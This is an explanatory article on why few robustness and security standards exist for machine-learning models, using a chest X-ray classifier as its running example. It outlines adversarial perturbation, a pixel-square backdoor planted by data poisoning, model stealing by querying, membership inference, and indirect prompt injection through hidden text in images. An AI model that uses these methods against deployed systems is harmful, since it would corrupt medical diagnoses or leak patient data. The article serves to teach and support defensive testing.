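# Robustness and Security Standards for Machine-Learning Models: Why Few Are Agreed and How They Are Being Built

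## What would a robustness or security standard for a machine-learning model be?

In machine learning, robustness means how well a model keeps performing when its inputs or surroundings change, whether by accident or by attack. Security means resistance to deliberate attempts to alter the model's behaviour, steal it or extract its data. A standard for either would be a document, agreed by a recognised body, that engineers could use to check a model much as they check a car's brakes. Standards bodies have published a good deal on both subjects, mostly terms and procedures, but as of December 2026 they have not agreed how robust or secure a model has to be.

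### Training, inference and an example

A machine-learning model is a program that gets its behaviour from data. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), divides a model's life into two stages, training and deployment. In training, developers give an algorithm many examples, usually with the right answers, and the algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers (its parameters) to minimise a measure of error. In deployment, the model receives new examples without answers and makes predictions, which is called inference. Before deployment, developers normally test the model on examples they held back from training. The share it gets right is its accuracy.

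A classifier that flags disease in chest X-rays, for example, is trained on X-rays with labels such as "pneumonia" or "normal". Once it is in use, a hospital sends it a new X-ray and it returns a label or a probability. Several research groups have built classifiers like this and then made them fail, each in a different way. Because their models and test images differ, the figures below show that each failure can happen but can't be used to rank the failures by severity.

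### How a model can fail

A model can fail without being attacked when the data it is used on differs from its training data, which researchers call domain shift or natural shift. *NeuroPlast*, a 2026 paper on medical image classifiers, describes a pneumonia model trained on X-rays of children in Guangzhou. Its accuracy was 97.9% on images from the same collection but 79.5% on X-rays from a database covering Qatar and Bangladesh. On the second set, it still caught 99.4% of the pneumonia cases but flagged about four in ten normal X-rays as diseased. *An ensemble model approach for identifying pulmonary tuberculosis on chest X-ray* describes the same pattern in tuberculosis models, which were close to perfect on in-house images and worse, sometimes unusably so, on images from elsewhere. It attributes this to differences in scanners, settings, patients and types of lesion between collections,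 because a model trained on only one collection often learns features that are peculiar to it and unrelated to the disease.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, and on purpose, so that the model gets it wrong. The simplest recipe turns training on its head. Training works out how to change the parameters so that the error shrinks; the attacker works out how to change the pixels so that the error grows, and moves each pixel a small step that way:

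x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here x is the original image, y its correct label, θ the parameters, J the error and ε the size of the step. Gabriel and Yusuf (2026), in *Adversarial Fragility and Language Vulnerability in Clinical AI*, ran an attack of this family on a classifier that sorts chest X-rays into COVID-19, other pneumonia and normal. With a step of 2.1% of the brightness range, which is too small for the eye to see, accuracy fell from 89.3% to 62.0%. The classifier mislabelled 13 of the 50 COVID-19 patients as having another pneumonia. The test used only 150 images, and the 95% confidence interval for the 62.0% figure is about 54% to 70%, but even a fall to 70% would be large.

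A model should change its answer if an altered X-ray really shows a different condition. Pal, Narayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images*, had a clinician check for this. They used an image generator, guided by a text prompt, to re-create each X-ray. They adjusted only how the prompt was encoded, leaving the generator and the classifier unchanged, until the classifier failed while the image stayed close to the original. One classifier's score for detecting atelectasis, a collapse of part of the lung, dropped from 0.79 to 0.39, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The clinician's reading stayed the same for 95.9% of the altered images. For classifiers that judge many diseases at once, the figure was only 73.8%, so in roughly a quarter of those cases the attack may have changed the image's medical content as well as the model's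 answer.

Both teams used the model's inner workings to compute their changes. This is a white-box attack, which assumes full knowledge of the system. In a black-box attack, the attacker can do little more than send inputs and read the outputs. Vassilev and colleagues consider black-box attacks more practical and regard white-box attacks as a way to test a system against the worst case. A threat model is a statement of what an attacker knows, wants and can change, and a figure for robustness under attack means little without one.

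An attacker can also act earlier, by tampering with the training data so that the trained model misbehaves. This is called data poisoning. Tamang (2026), in *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection*, used it to plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger that forces a particular answer, in a chest X-ray classifier. Tamang drew a bright three-by-three-pixel square near the corner of 1% of the training images (about 47 out of 4,708) and changed their labels to one fixed answer. The trained classifier then gave that answer for 98.9% of new images from the other class that carried the square. Its accuracy on ordinary images averaged 86.9%, against 86.6% without poisoning, so a routine accuracy test would not have revealed the backdoor. The images were only 28 by 28 pixels, far smaller than a clinical X-ray, and the experiment does not show how many poisoned images an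 attack on a full-sized system would take.

In model poisoning, the attacker changes the model itself. Vassilev and colleagues find this mostly in two settings. One is federated learning, in which several parties, such as hospitals, train a shared model by sending updates to a central server, and one of them sends a harmful update. The other is the supply chain, where a supplier adds malicious code to a model that others then build on. The X-ray classifier can be poisoned through the supply chain. Gabriel and Yusuf, for instance, adapted a network already trained on a large public collection of images, and anyone who had tampered with that network could have affected theirs.

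Other attackers try to copy a model by querying it, which is called model extraction. In *Assessing Risk of Stealing Proprietary Models for Medical Imaging Tasks*, Raj, Swaika and colleagues (2025) sent 5,000 images to a classifier of gallbladder cancer in ultrasound scans, saw only the top label for each, and trained a copy on the answers. The original was 90% accurate and their best copy reached 77%, above the 70% and 68% recorded for two radiologists. *Medical Multimodal Model Stealing Attacks via Adversarial Domain Alignment* (2025) describes a related attack on models that write reports on chest X-rays. The attacker alters an image to push a partly trained copy towards a chosen report, sends the altered image to the original model, adds the reply to the copy's training data, and repeats until the query budget runs out.

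Training data can leak too. In membership inference, the attacker tries to find out whether a particular person's record was in the training set. Models that have partly memorised their training data tend to make more confident predictions on it. The attacker trains "shadow" models on their own data, measures how confidence differs between records in those models' training data and other records, and uses the difference to infer whether the person's record was in the target model's training set. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) notes that small hospital datasets make this easier, because models memorise more of them. If the X-rays all came from a tuberculosis clinic, membership alone would suggest that the person had been a patient there. Data reconstruction recovers the content of the records themselves.

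Prompt injection means placing instructions in a language model's input to make it act against its intended use. CEN/CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a draft European standard on cybersecurity, distinguishes direct injection, in which the attacker gives the instructions to the system, from indirect injection, in which the attacker plants them in a document or web page that the system later processes. A plain X-ray classifier is immune because it takes an image, returns a label and has no channel for instructions. A vision-language model, which handles both images and text and could draft the radiologist's report, does have such a channel. *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* lists invisible characters, file metadata and the image itself among the possible hiding places. For example, an attacker could add faint text at the edge of an X-ray telling the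 model to report healthy lungs.

### Four kinds of standard

A technical standard sets terms, processes, tests or required levels. These are different jobs, and car brakes show the difference.

A vocabulary standard fixes what words mean. ISO 8855, for example, defines the terms engineers use for a vehicle's motion. A management-system standard covers how an organisation runs its processes. Many car-parts makers follow an automotive version of the quality standard ISO 9001, which covers tasks such as keeping records, correcting faults and auditing the factory, but certification does not guarantee that a firm's brakes are well designed. A test-method standard sets out how to measure something, so that two laboratories get comparable results. ISO 21994 does this for the stopping distance of cars with anti-lock brakes, but it contains no pass mark. A required performance level sets the pass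 mark. The US federal standard for car brakes, for example, requires a car to be able to stop from 100 km/h within 70 metres.

Encryption modules, the chips and software that scramble sensitive data, also have required levels. The US standard FIPS 140-3 defines four security levels, and an accredited laboratory tests each module against the level its maker claims. Vassilev and colleagues point out that modern cryptography often rests on algorithms whose security mathematicians can prove under stated conditions, but that no comparable proofs exist for widely used machine-learning algorithms.

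Machine learning has standards of the first three kinds. Under robustness, the AI Standards Hub, a British online catalogue, lists a vocabulary of trustworthiness (ISO/IEC TS 5723) and a terminology for AI-based medical devices (IEEE 2802), which would cover the X-ray classifier. ISO/IEC 42001 is a management standard for how an organisation governs its AI work. Tamang observes that such frameworks give an organisation a policy structure but do not supply technical evidence about a model. For test methods, the catalogue lists IEEE 3129, which describes tests of image-recognition services under interference and adversarial attack, and the ISO/IEC 24029 series covers the robustness of neural networks.

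### Who writes them, and what force they have

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) write most of their computing standards together. Their joint subcommittees include SC 42, which handles AI, and SC 27, which handles information security. Their European counterparts, CEN and CENELEC, set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, has a committee on securing AI. The IEEE, a professional association of engineers, also publishes standards. NIST is a government agency whose AI publications are mainly guidance.

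These bodies have produced many standards, but few concern the robustness of models. In *Review of EU and international standards*, written for an EU-funded project on AI in safety-critical systems, Mavroyiannos, Gurov and colleagues (2026) counted 886 standards from five ISO/IEC, CEN-CENELEC and ETSI committees, 734 published and 152 in draft. Screening by title and scope left 28 published standards and 19 drafts. From the 28, they chose two for close study as directly applicable to neural-network robustness, both from the ISO/IEC 24029 series. The total of 886 overstates the size of the field because SC 27's list covers all of information security, and the choice of two reflects one project's needs.

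A committee's experts first write and revise a working draft of a standard. The draft then goes to public enquiry, when national standards bodies gather comments. After further revision, the national bodies vote, and if the vote succeeds the standard is published. The CEN/CENELEC cybersecurity draft, prEN 18282, reached the enquiry stage in May 2026. Its cover carries a warning that it is not a European Standard and may change without notice. If it passes, the members of CEN and CENELEC, from 34 countries, will have to adopt it unchanged as a national standard.

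Most standards are voluntary, and a company that ignores them breaks no law. Vassilev and colleagues say so explicitly in their NIST catalogue. A standard gains legal force when a law contains it or refers to it. The 70-metre braking rule is a federal regulation, and US federal agencies that use encryption to protect sensitive data must use validated modules. The European Union has an intermediate arrangement, the harmonised standard. The European Commission requested the cybersecurity draft to support the EU AI Act. Once the Commission cites such a standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a product which meets the standard also meets the legal requirements it covers. A company may still comply in another way, but it must then show that its product meets those requirements.

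No organisation has agreed on a machine-learning equivalent of the 70 metres, whether voluntary or legally backed. For the X-ray classifier, such a requirement might say, with invented figures, that the model must still label 85 images in 100 correctly on X-rays from hospitals that supplied no training data, against an attacker who knows every parameter and may change each pixel by up to 2%. Vassilev and colleagues decline to recommend any acceptable level of risk because it depends too heavily on the application. The scope of the CEN/CENELEC draft includes objective criteria for deciding whether a protective measure is adequate, but its stated aim is an "appropriate" level of cybersecurity for the system's purpose and surroundings. Where a technique is not reasonably attainable, a provider may use a different measure and justify it in the technical documentation.

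## Why do developers make models work before they make them robust?

Developers have no required level of robustness to meet, so they decide for themselves how much is enough, and most start with accuracy. Lewis, Ozkaya and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Model for Machine Learning Components*, asked 22 practitioners in August and September 2025 which properties of a model they test or ought to test. About 19% of the 128 answers concerned the quality of the predictions, chiefly accuracy, and no other property accounted for more than about 6%. Yet the same people put robustness in the top five when they rated 30 properties for importance. These practitioners value robustness more than they test it, though the percentages are rough because the sample is small.

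Four explanations are common: robust training is expensive, buyers can't tell whether a model is robust, many developers don't know how to attack a model, and researchers get more credit for accuracy than for robustness. The evidence is stronger for some of these than for others, and some developers may be right to leave robustness until later.

### What robust training costs

The best-known way to make a model robust is adversarial training, in which developers attack the model throughout its training and train it on the results. Where ordinary training minimises the average error, adversarial training minimises the error that remains after an attacker has done their worst:

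min over θ of the average of [ max over δ in S of J(θ, x + δ, y) ]

J, θ, x and y mean the same as in the earlier formula for an adversarial example. δ is the change made to the image, and S is the set of changes that the threat model allows, such as changes of up to 2% of the brightness range per pixel.

The training program starts with the inner part of this formula. It takes a small batch of X-rays and attacks each one with the same kind of small pixel step. It trims any change that exceeds the limit and repeats the step several times, because one step seldom finds the worst change. It then adjusts the parameters to reduce the error on the altered X-rays. The alterations are then out of date, so the program has to compute new ones for the next batch.

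Adversarial training multiplies training time because each attack step takes roughly as much computation as an ordinary adjustment of the parameters. Both need one pass forwards through the network and one pass back. With ten attack steps per adjustment, training takes about eleven times as long. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) says that robust models may also need more training data.

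"Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy" mainly argues that making a model robust can also lower its ordinary accuracy. The researchers tested adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs altered to fool it. With few training examples, it raised accuracy on unaltered images, most clearly for handwritten digits. As they added data, the gain shrank and then became a loss. With the full training sets, the stronger the attack they trained against, the further accuracy fell.

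To explain the loss, Tsipras and colleagues built an artificial classification task simple enough to prove things about. As an analogy, suppose that one strong clue in an X-ray, a cloudy patch, matches the diagnosis in 95% of patients. Thousands of faint clues in the texture of the image are each almost useless, but together they give the right diagnosis more than 99% of the time. Ordinary training favours the faint clues because together they are more accurate. An attacker limited to tiny changes can't remove the patch, but can nudge all the faint clues until they match the opposite diagnosis.

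If an attacker reverses the faint clues in the X-ray of a sick patient with a patch, the classifier can't tell it from the X-ray of a healthy patient who happens to have a patch. It must give both the same answer, so it can be right about one only by being wrong about the other. The strong clue is misleading in 5% of ordinary cases. A classifier with 99% accuracy is wrong on only 1% of all ordinary cases, so it can get at most a fifth of the misleading ones wrong. It can therefore be right on at most a fifth of the attacked patients whose strong clue is correct. They make up 95% of all patients, so that fifth is 19% of the total. Reaching 19% takes every mistake that 99% accuracy allows, so the classifier can't also be right about attacked patients whose strong clue is misleading, and 19% is the most it can score under attack.

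If the strong clue is right with probability p, a classifier with an ordinary error rate of e can have a robust accuracy of at most e × p/(1 − p). When p is 95%, that limit is 76% for a classifier with 96% ordinary accuracy. It rises to 95% for a classifier with 95% ordinary accuracy, which can reach it by ignoring the faint clues. More data would not raise these limits, because the task itself creates the conflict between ordinary and robust accuracy.

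Real X-rays may not be like this. Tsipras and colleagues accept that a classifier both accurate and robust may exist for real images, and note that people often assume one does because humans seem to manage both. They make a weaker claim about real data, that even if such a classifier exists, today's models may rely on fragile clues and lose accuracy when training removes them.

Other work from the period found the same pattern. *What Do Adversarially Robust Models Look At?* (2019) cites many studies in which robust training lowered ordinary accuracy, and one comparison of 18 image-recognition networks in which the more accurate networks were easier to fool. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the error under attack into two parts:

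robust error = natural error + boundary error

Natural error is the share of inputs that the model gets wrong without any attack. Boundary error is the share it gets right, but so narrowly that a permitted change would make it get them wrong. The COVID-19 classifier that Gabriel and Yusuf attacked had a natural error of 10.7% and an error of 38.0% under attack, so its boundary error was at least 27.3 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues built a training method, TRADES, that lets developers choose how much weight to give each kind of error, although the trade-off between them remains. TRADES won a 2018 robustness competition with about 2,000 submissions.

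Recent reviews still report a loss of accuracy. Appel (2025), in *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security*, writes that defences often produce a more robust but less accurate model, and Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, list accuracy among the things that robustness measures can reduce. This is good evidence that the methods people have tried commonly reduce accuracy, but it doesn't prove that the loss is unavoidable on every dataset.

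Practitioners seem to expect security practices to reduce accuracy. In *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 professionals, and about two thirds thought security practices would affect accuracy more than anything else. Owotogbe and colleagues asked 128 practitioners to rate 43 proposed requirements for robustness audits. Checking training-time defences such as adversarial training was one of the two least popular, though 73% still agreed with it, compared with an average of 81%.

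Adversarial training requires attacking every batch throughout training, and a developer might decide against it because of the computation involved. Testing a finished model on a few hundred attacked images takes a tiny fraction of that computation, so computation is a poor explanation for not testing at all.

### What buyers can see

A hospital choosing an X-ray model can compare accuracy, speed and price. It can also try the model on its own X-rays, which would reveal some problems with unfamiliar scanners or patients. But it will rarely have anyone who can test how the model behaves under attack. Economists have studied markets like this since George Akerlof's 1970 paper on used cars, in which sellers know which cars are bad and buyers don't.

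In this example, two X-ray models, one ordinary and one robust, have the same advertised accuracy. The prices are invented and are in thousands of euros a year.

| | Ordinary model | Robust model |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to the developer | 80 | 110 |
| Worth to the hospital | 100 | 150 |
| Gain to share between them | 20 | 40 |

If hospitals could tell the models apart, they would buy the robust one, because it costs 30 more to supply but is worth 50 more. But suppose they can't, and believe that half the models on sale are robust. They will then pay up to 125 for either, the average of 100 and 150. At that price the ordinary model earns its developer 45 and the robust one 15, so a developer who skips the robustness work makes an extra 30.

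Some developers skip robust training, and hospitals gradually learn that fewer models are robust. When only one in five is, hospitals will pay no more than 110 for a model, and the developer of a robust one only breaks even. If the share falls further, the robust model leaves the market. Hospitals then buy ordinary models for 100 or less, although both they and the developer would have gained from trading the robust one. If robust training also lowers the advertised accuracy by two points, the robust model looks worse from the start.

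There is decent evidence for the argument's premise that robustness is hard to see. Appel reports that fewer than half of the published machine-learning models in a 2022 study had a model card, a short document describing a model's purpose and performance. Developers had filled in the section on risks, limitations and biases in less than 20% of those cards. CloudTweaks' *Stanford 2026 AI Index Report* (2026), a blog's account of Stanford University's yearly survey of AI, notes that almost all leading developers publish capability scores but report robustness inconsistently, if at all.

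More buyers are checking the security of AI tools. In the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook* for 2026, 64% of organisations said they assessed the security of their AI tools, up from 37% a year earlier. The respondents were 804 executives, academics, officials and others from 92 countries, according to AB magazine's *Companies strengthen cyber defences*, and many of them lead cybersecurity work, so they are probably more careful than most. But the UK government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), carried out between August and December 2025, found that 31% of businesses were using, adopting or considering AI, and only 24% of those had security measures in place for its risks. An assessment in either survey might be a questionnaire about passwords and data storage, and neither figure measures how many buyers ask for robust accuracy.

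These sources measure what developers disclose and what buyers check, but not prices, so the claim that the market underpays for robustness is only an inference, though a reasonable one. It also depends on Akerlof's assumption that sellers know the quality of what they sell, which many model developers have never measured.

### What practitioners know how to do

Kumar, Nyström and colleagues at Microsoft (2020) carried out the first industry study of the problem, *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives*. They interviewed the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for security at each of 28 organisations, most of them large and in fields such as cybersecurity, healthcare and government. Only five organisations had a working knowledge of attacks on machine learning, and only six were ready to assign staff to the problem. Of the 25 that gave a usable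 answer, 22 lacked the right tools to secure their models, though the paper's introduction gives this figure as 25 of 28. Many security analysts assumed that popular toolkits such as TensorFlow and PyTorch were already hardened against attack, and organisations that rented models expected the provider to have secured them.

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, surveyed 139 practitioners, of whom 82% reported knowledge of machine learning, 35% of security and 29% of attacks on machine learning. People who knew more about such attacks worried more about them. The researchers included a made-up attack to check that respondents weren't alarmed by anything that sounded technical, and respondents rated it clearly less relevant than the real ones. Appel cites another study from those years, in which almost two thirds of practitioners called security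 important or very important, while 24% had never heard of any of four common attacks. Appel partly blames universities for teaching so little of the subject.

These results are several years old, and most date from before large language models became everyday products. The newer surveys are small or skewed, but they suggest that testing has become more familiar without becoming routine. In Owotogbe and colleagues' survey, published in October 2026, 57% of the 128 respondents had taken part in robustness testing and 23% in monitoring robustness after deployment. Forty per cent had less than a year's experience of assessing robustness, and 57% were aged 18 to 24. The share who had taken part in testing can't be compared with the five organisations in 28 to show progress, because one study counted individuals answering a questionnaire about robustness and the other counted organisations.

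In *Ensuring Robustness in ML-enabled Software Systems* (2025), Abdelkader, Abdelrazek and colleagues asked 30 practitioners to pick their five biggest problems with models in use. Nineteen chose silent failure, in which a model gives a wrong answer with no error message, and 17 chose data that differed from the training data. Nine chose adversarial attacks. Nineteen practitioners relied on user feedback to find out that a model was going wrong, while 16 used monitoring tools. *Understanding Practitioners Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), a survey of 91 practitioners, found that monitoring tools also made work for people, who had to learn, integrate, configure and then manage them.

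Another reason is the difficulty of testing. Lewis and colleagues' respondents rated resistance to malicious use as the hardest of all 30 properties to test. One respondent said that ordinary software passes or fails its tests, while tests of a model produce a spread of results that someone has to interpret.

Kakkad and colleagues found that concern about attacks went with a background in security but not with one in machine learning. The evidence is weak, because the study had only 12 participants, some recruited at a cybersecurity conference in 2023, and one of its two measures of machine-learning background narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056). The finding does fit Grosse and colleagues' larger survey, but neither study shows that training would make developers more concerned, since people who already worry about attacks may be the ones who study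 security. Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026) ranks gaps in knowledge first among the obstacles that organisations face, at 59%, ahead of budgets at 48%. This suggests that lack of skill is at least as large a barrier as money, though "responsible AI" covers much more than robustness.

### What earns credit in research

A researcher with a new method usually has to show that it beats earlier methods on a public test set. The test images normally come from the same collection as the training images, so relying on fragile clues doesn't lower a model's score. A method that was much more robust but two points less accurate on ordinary images would rank lower. Companies build on the methods and pre-trained models that rank highest.

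This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The lopsided reporting that CloudTweaks describes concerns the scores companies publish, not why researchers choose their topics. There is also evidence against the simple version, because researchers do work on robustness when someone scores the results. Kumar and colleagues already called scholarship on attacks "booming" in 2020, the contest that TRADES won drew thousands of entries, and robustness has its own leaderboard, RobustBench.

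A better-supported complaint is that researchers in this field have too little contact with the people who build products. Appel's review finds that researchers mostly study single models in development, whereas companies run models inside larger systems, and that results often fail to reach practitioners. The two groups also worry about different attacks. Most research on attacks concerns altered inputs, known as adversarial examples. When Kumar and colleagues asked organisations which attack would hurt them most, ten named data poisoning, six model theft and only two adversarial examples.

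### When waiting makes sense

Perhaps practitioners ignore much of this research for good reason, as Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) argue in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*. The attacks described above use gradients, which show how the error responds to each pixel. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) recounts that the team brought together people from industry and universities and could not identify a real attacker who had used gradients. Appel also concludes from their work that security is a matter of economics. A defence is worth having if it raises the attacker's costs a lot and the defender's only a little.

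The earlier hospital example shows how this weakens the hidden-quality argument. Suppose the hospital is concerned only about a gradient-based attack, which has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year and would cause €2 million of damage. Preventing it is then worth €2,000 a year, while the robust model costs an extra €30,000. With these invented figures, the hospital is right not to pay, and a low price for robustness doesn't show that the market is failing.

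*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that most defences against gradient attacks take substantial resources and bring little benefit in systems that watch computer networks for intruders. Outsiders don't have the model's parameters, and operators don't let them send it queries. The measurements the model uses also depend on one another, so an attacker can't adjust each one freely, as they could with pixels. Simple changes made without knowledge of the model are the more practical threat.

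Many of Grosse and colleagues' respondents reasoned in the same way about their own products. About half rated the chance of an attack on their AI systems in the next year as low or very low, and 17% rated it as high or very high. Those who dismissed poisoning most often explained that outsiders couldn't reach their training data. One respondent's organisation used only data from clinical studies it ran itself. Only five of the 139 respondents described an incident that the researchers could classify as an attack on machine learning. Two of those incidents involved self-driving vehicles, and the respondents who described them doubted that they were intentional.

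The case for waiting is weak, though, because few organisations would notice such an attack. Kumar and colleagues found that security engineers mostly had no means of detecting one, and a model that fails silently leaves little to investigate. We would therefore expect a low count of incidents whether attacks are rare or just go undetected.

The argument for putting off robustness fails outright where many people can try inputs and have a reason to. One of Grosse and colleagues' respondents had watched users submit different comments to find out what would set off its spam and abuse filters, then share the answers so that others could get past them. The users did not need the model's gradients to do this. Prompt injection is similar, since the attacker only has to write instructions. Real attackers prefer simple methods, which is a reason to put off defences against elaborate attacks but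 not against simple ones.

Keeping a model's parameters secret also protects it less than it seems to. Tsipras and colleagues note that adversarial examples made for one model often fool another trained separately on similar data, so an attacker can develop them on a substitute model. One way to get a substitute is to copy the target, as Raj and colleagues did with the gallbladder classifier. A developer who starts from a public pre-trained network makes this easier, because the attacker can start from the same network.

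Much of robustness has nothing to do with attackers. The pneumonia model trained in Guangzhou did worse on X-rays from abroad. Abdelkader and colleagues' respondents named shifts in data almost twice as often as attacks. Even a hospital that isn't worried about gradient-based attacks has good reason to test a model on its own patients before relying on it.

Developers can add some defences later than others. They can limit the number of queries after a product is on sale. Adversarial training has to happen while the program is setting the model's parameters, so a developer who puts it off and later needs it has to train the model again.

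## Why is robustness hard to turn into a pass-or-fail test?

A brake test gives a clear pass or fail because an engineer can measure the stopping distance and compare it with a limit of 70 metres. The usual measure of robustness to attack is robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a model still gets right under the worst change the threat model allows. For most models, nobody can compute this share exactly, and it depends heavily on which changes the threat model allows.

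### The worst allowed change

In symbols:

robust accuracy = average over (x, y) of [ min over x′ with D(x, x′) ≤ ε of 1{f(x′) = y} ]

Here x and y are again an image and its correct label, and f is the model. x′ is a changed version of the image, D measures its distance from the original, and ε is the largest distance allowed. The term 1{f(x′) = y} equals 1 if the model labels x′ correctly and 0 if it doesn't. The minimum is 1 only if the model is right about every allowed version of the image. The average is the share of images for which that is true. If ε is zero, the formula gives ordinary accuracy.

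Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) explain in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that ordinary accuracy is easy to estimate from a few hundred or a few thousand examples, but the worst case usually takes too much computation to find. Suppose an X-ray is 224 pixels square, with 256 levels of grey, and each pixel may change by up to 2% of the brightness range. Each of the 50,176 pixels can then take up to 11 values, so the number of allowed versions has about 52,000 digits. Trying versions at random doesn't help much. If a system fails one time in a billion, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, whereas an attacker deliberately searches for one.

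Testers therefore run attacks, which are searches for a change that makes the model fail. If an attack finds one, the model has certainly failed on that image. If it finds nothing, there may be nothing to find or the search may have been too weak, and the tester can't tell which. Any attack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, as this invented example shows:

| Test of one model on 1,000 X-rays | Still read correctly | Measured accuracy |
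|---|---|---|
| No attack | 950 | 95% |
| Attack A | 600 | 60% |
| Attacks A and B | 450 | 45% |

If the pass mark were 50%, the same model would pass a test that used only attack A and fail one that used both attacks. Its true robust accuracy on these X-rays might be 45%, 20% or zero.

The result also depends on how testers combine attacks. Suppose that attack B alone leaves 550 X-rays correctly read. A tester who reported the worse of the two separate results would report 55%. But a real attacker can use whichever attack works on a given X-ray, so the right figure is 45%, the share still read correctly under both attacks. Carlini and colleagues recommend counting this way, image by image.

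Testing on 1,000 X-rays adds a sampling error of about three percentage points in either direction. A larger test set would reduce that error, but it wouldn't correct the error from a weak attack, which always makes the model look more robust than it is. Only a mathematical proof, known as certified robustness, gives a lower bound on the model's robustness.

Weak attacks often make a model look much more robust than it is. In 2020, Croce and Hein introduced AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, and retested more than 50 defended models. In all but one case they measured lower robust accuracy than earlier tests had, often by more than ten points (Talluri, 2026, *AUTO-ART*). AutoAttack became a standard test, but it was also too weak for some models. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) describes a program that fits its attack to each model. On 10 of 24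 defended models, the program found between 3.0% and 50.8% more adversarial examples than AutoAttack had.

### What the attacker may change

Testers have to fix the threat model before they measure anything. Carlini and colleagues point out that without one, a claim of robustness is either impossible or trivially easy to disprove. An attacker who may change every pixel by half the brightness range, for example, can turn any X-ray into the same plain grey rectangle, and no model can then do better than guessing. They also say that attackers must keep to the threat model the developer stated. If a developer claims robustness to changes of up to 2%, breaking the model with a 5% change may be useful research, but it doesn't refute the claim.

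Carlini and colleagues follow the cryptographic principle that a defender should assume the attacker knows how the system works and should keep secret only something easy to replace, such as a key. A model that withstands attackers with full knowledge will also withstand those with less, but the reverse doesn't hold.

Most robustness research on images limits how far each pixel may change. This limit is easy to check and lets researchers compare models, and changes within it seldom alter what a radiologist would see. But it leaves out many other changes that don't affect the diagnosis. A slight blur spreads the bright edge of a rib into the darker pixels beside it and can change those pixels by far more than 2%. A new scanner can shift the contrast of the whole image. Even moving an X-ray sideways by one pixel can exceed the limit, though no doctor would notice.

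Text has no brightness to limit, and counting changed words is a poor substitute. Rewriting "no sign of pneumonia" as "the lungs look clear" changes every word but keeps roughly the same meaning, while deleting only the word "no" reverses it.

Carlini and colleagues accept that the pixel limit is a poor match for real threats, but argue that a model that fails under such a narrow limit will almost certainly fail under more realistic ones. The pixel test is therefore more useful in a standard for rejecting models than for approving them.

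*Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) argues that a claim of robustness has to specify which aspect of performance should stay stable and which changes it should withstand. The pneumonia model trained in Guangzhou shows why the choice of performance measure matters. On X-rays from abroad, it would pass a test requiring it to catch 95% of pneumonia cases, but it flagged so many healthy patients as having pneumonia that it would fail a test requiring 85% accuracy.

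To show why the second matters, Tamponi and colleagues compare two published studies of neural networks that detect disease in images. In one, researchers tested a kidney-cancer model with six attacks, each at three strengths. In the other, they trained a tuberculosis model on X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen and tested it on X-rays from the United States. Both teams reported the same kind of score before and after the change, but the scores measure different abilities, and neither result shows how the model would have done on the other test.

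A standard could require a model to withstand every kind of change at once, but perhaps no current model would pass. Talluri reports on a 2023 benchmark in which Dai and colleagues tested 16 models against nine types of attack at 20 strengths. When they counted the worst result over all the attacks, the models did worse than random guessing, because an attacker can steer a model towards wrong answers. A standard could use the average over attack types instead, but an average hides the weakness that an attacker would choose. In Talluri's own tests of leading image models, the average was 23.5 points higher than the worst case.

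### Defences that passed their authors' tests

Defences have often passed their developers' tests and then failed tests run by other researchers. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences that a leading conference had accepted that year. Their developers claimed, without mathematical proof, that all nine were robust against attackers with full knowledge of the model. Seven worked mainly by depriving the usual attacks of a useful gradient, so those attacks missed adversarial examples that still existed. Stronger attacks that kept to each paper's threat model defeated six of the seven completely and one partly.

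Adversarial training held up, with a model keeping 47% accuracy on a collection of small photographs altered by up to about 3% of the brightness range. Four other defences that claimed robustness on the same photographs, at the same limit, kept between 0% and 9%. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still counts adversarial training among the few defences that survive strong tests, though it works poorly on very large models and doesn't carry over from one threat model to another. Its measured figures also need care, because TRADES, the training method that won the 2018 competition, can look more robust than it is under some settings, according to a 2025 finding that Talluri cites.

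After these failures, researchers began to test their defences with adaptive attacks, which the tester designs to defeat a particular defence. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, estimate that the share of defences tested this way rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They then attacked 13 recent defences from three major conferences. Almost all had already been tested with adaptive attacks, but the new attacks substantially reduced the measured accuracy of every one and showed that most of the defences added no robustness.

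Tramèr and colleagues broke all 13 defences without new techniques. The original testers had often reused an adaptive attack built for a different defence. Tramèr's team sent their results to the developers of all 13, and everyone who replied agreed that the attacks worked. The results show that expert reviewers at good conferences could not tell a sound test from an unsound one by reading the paper. They don't estimate how often published defences fail, because the team chose the 13 to illustrate a range of ideas.

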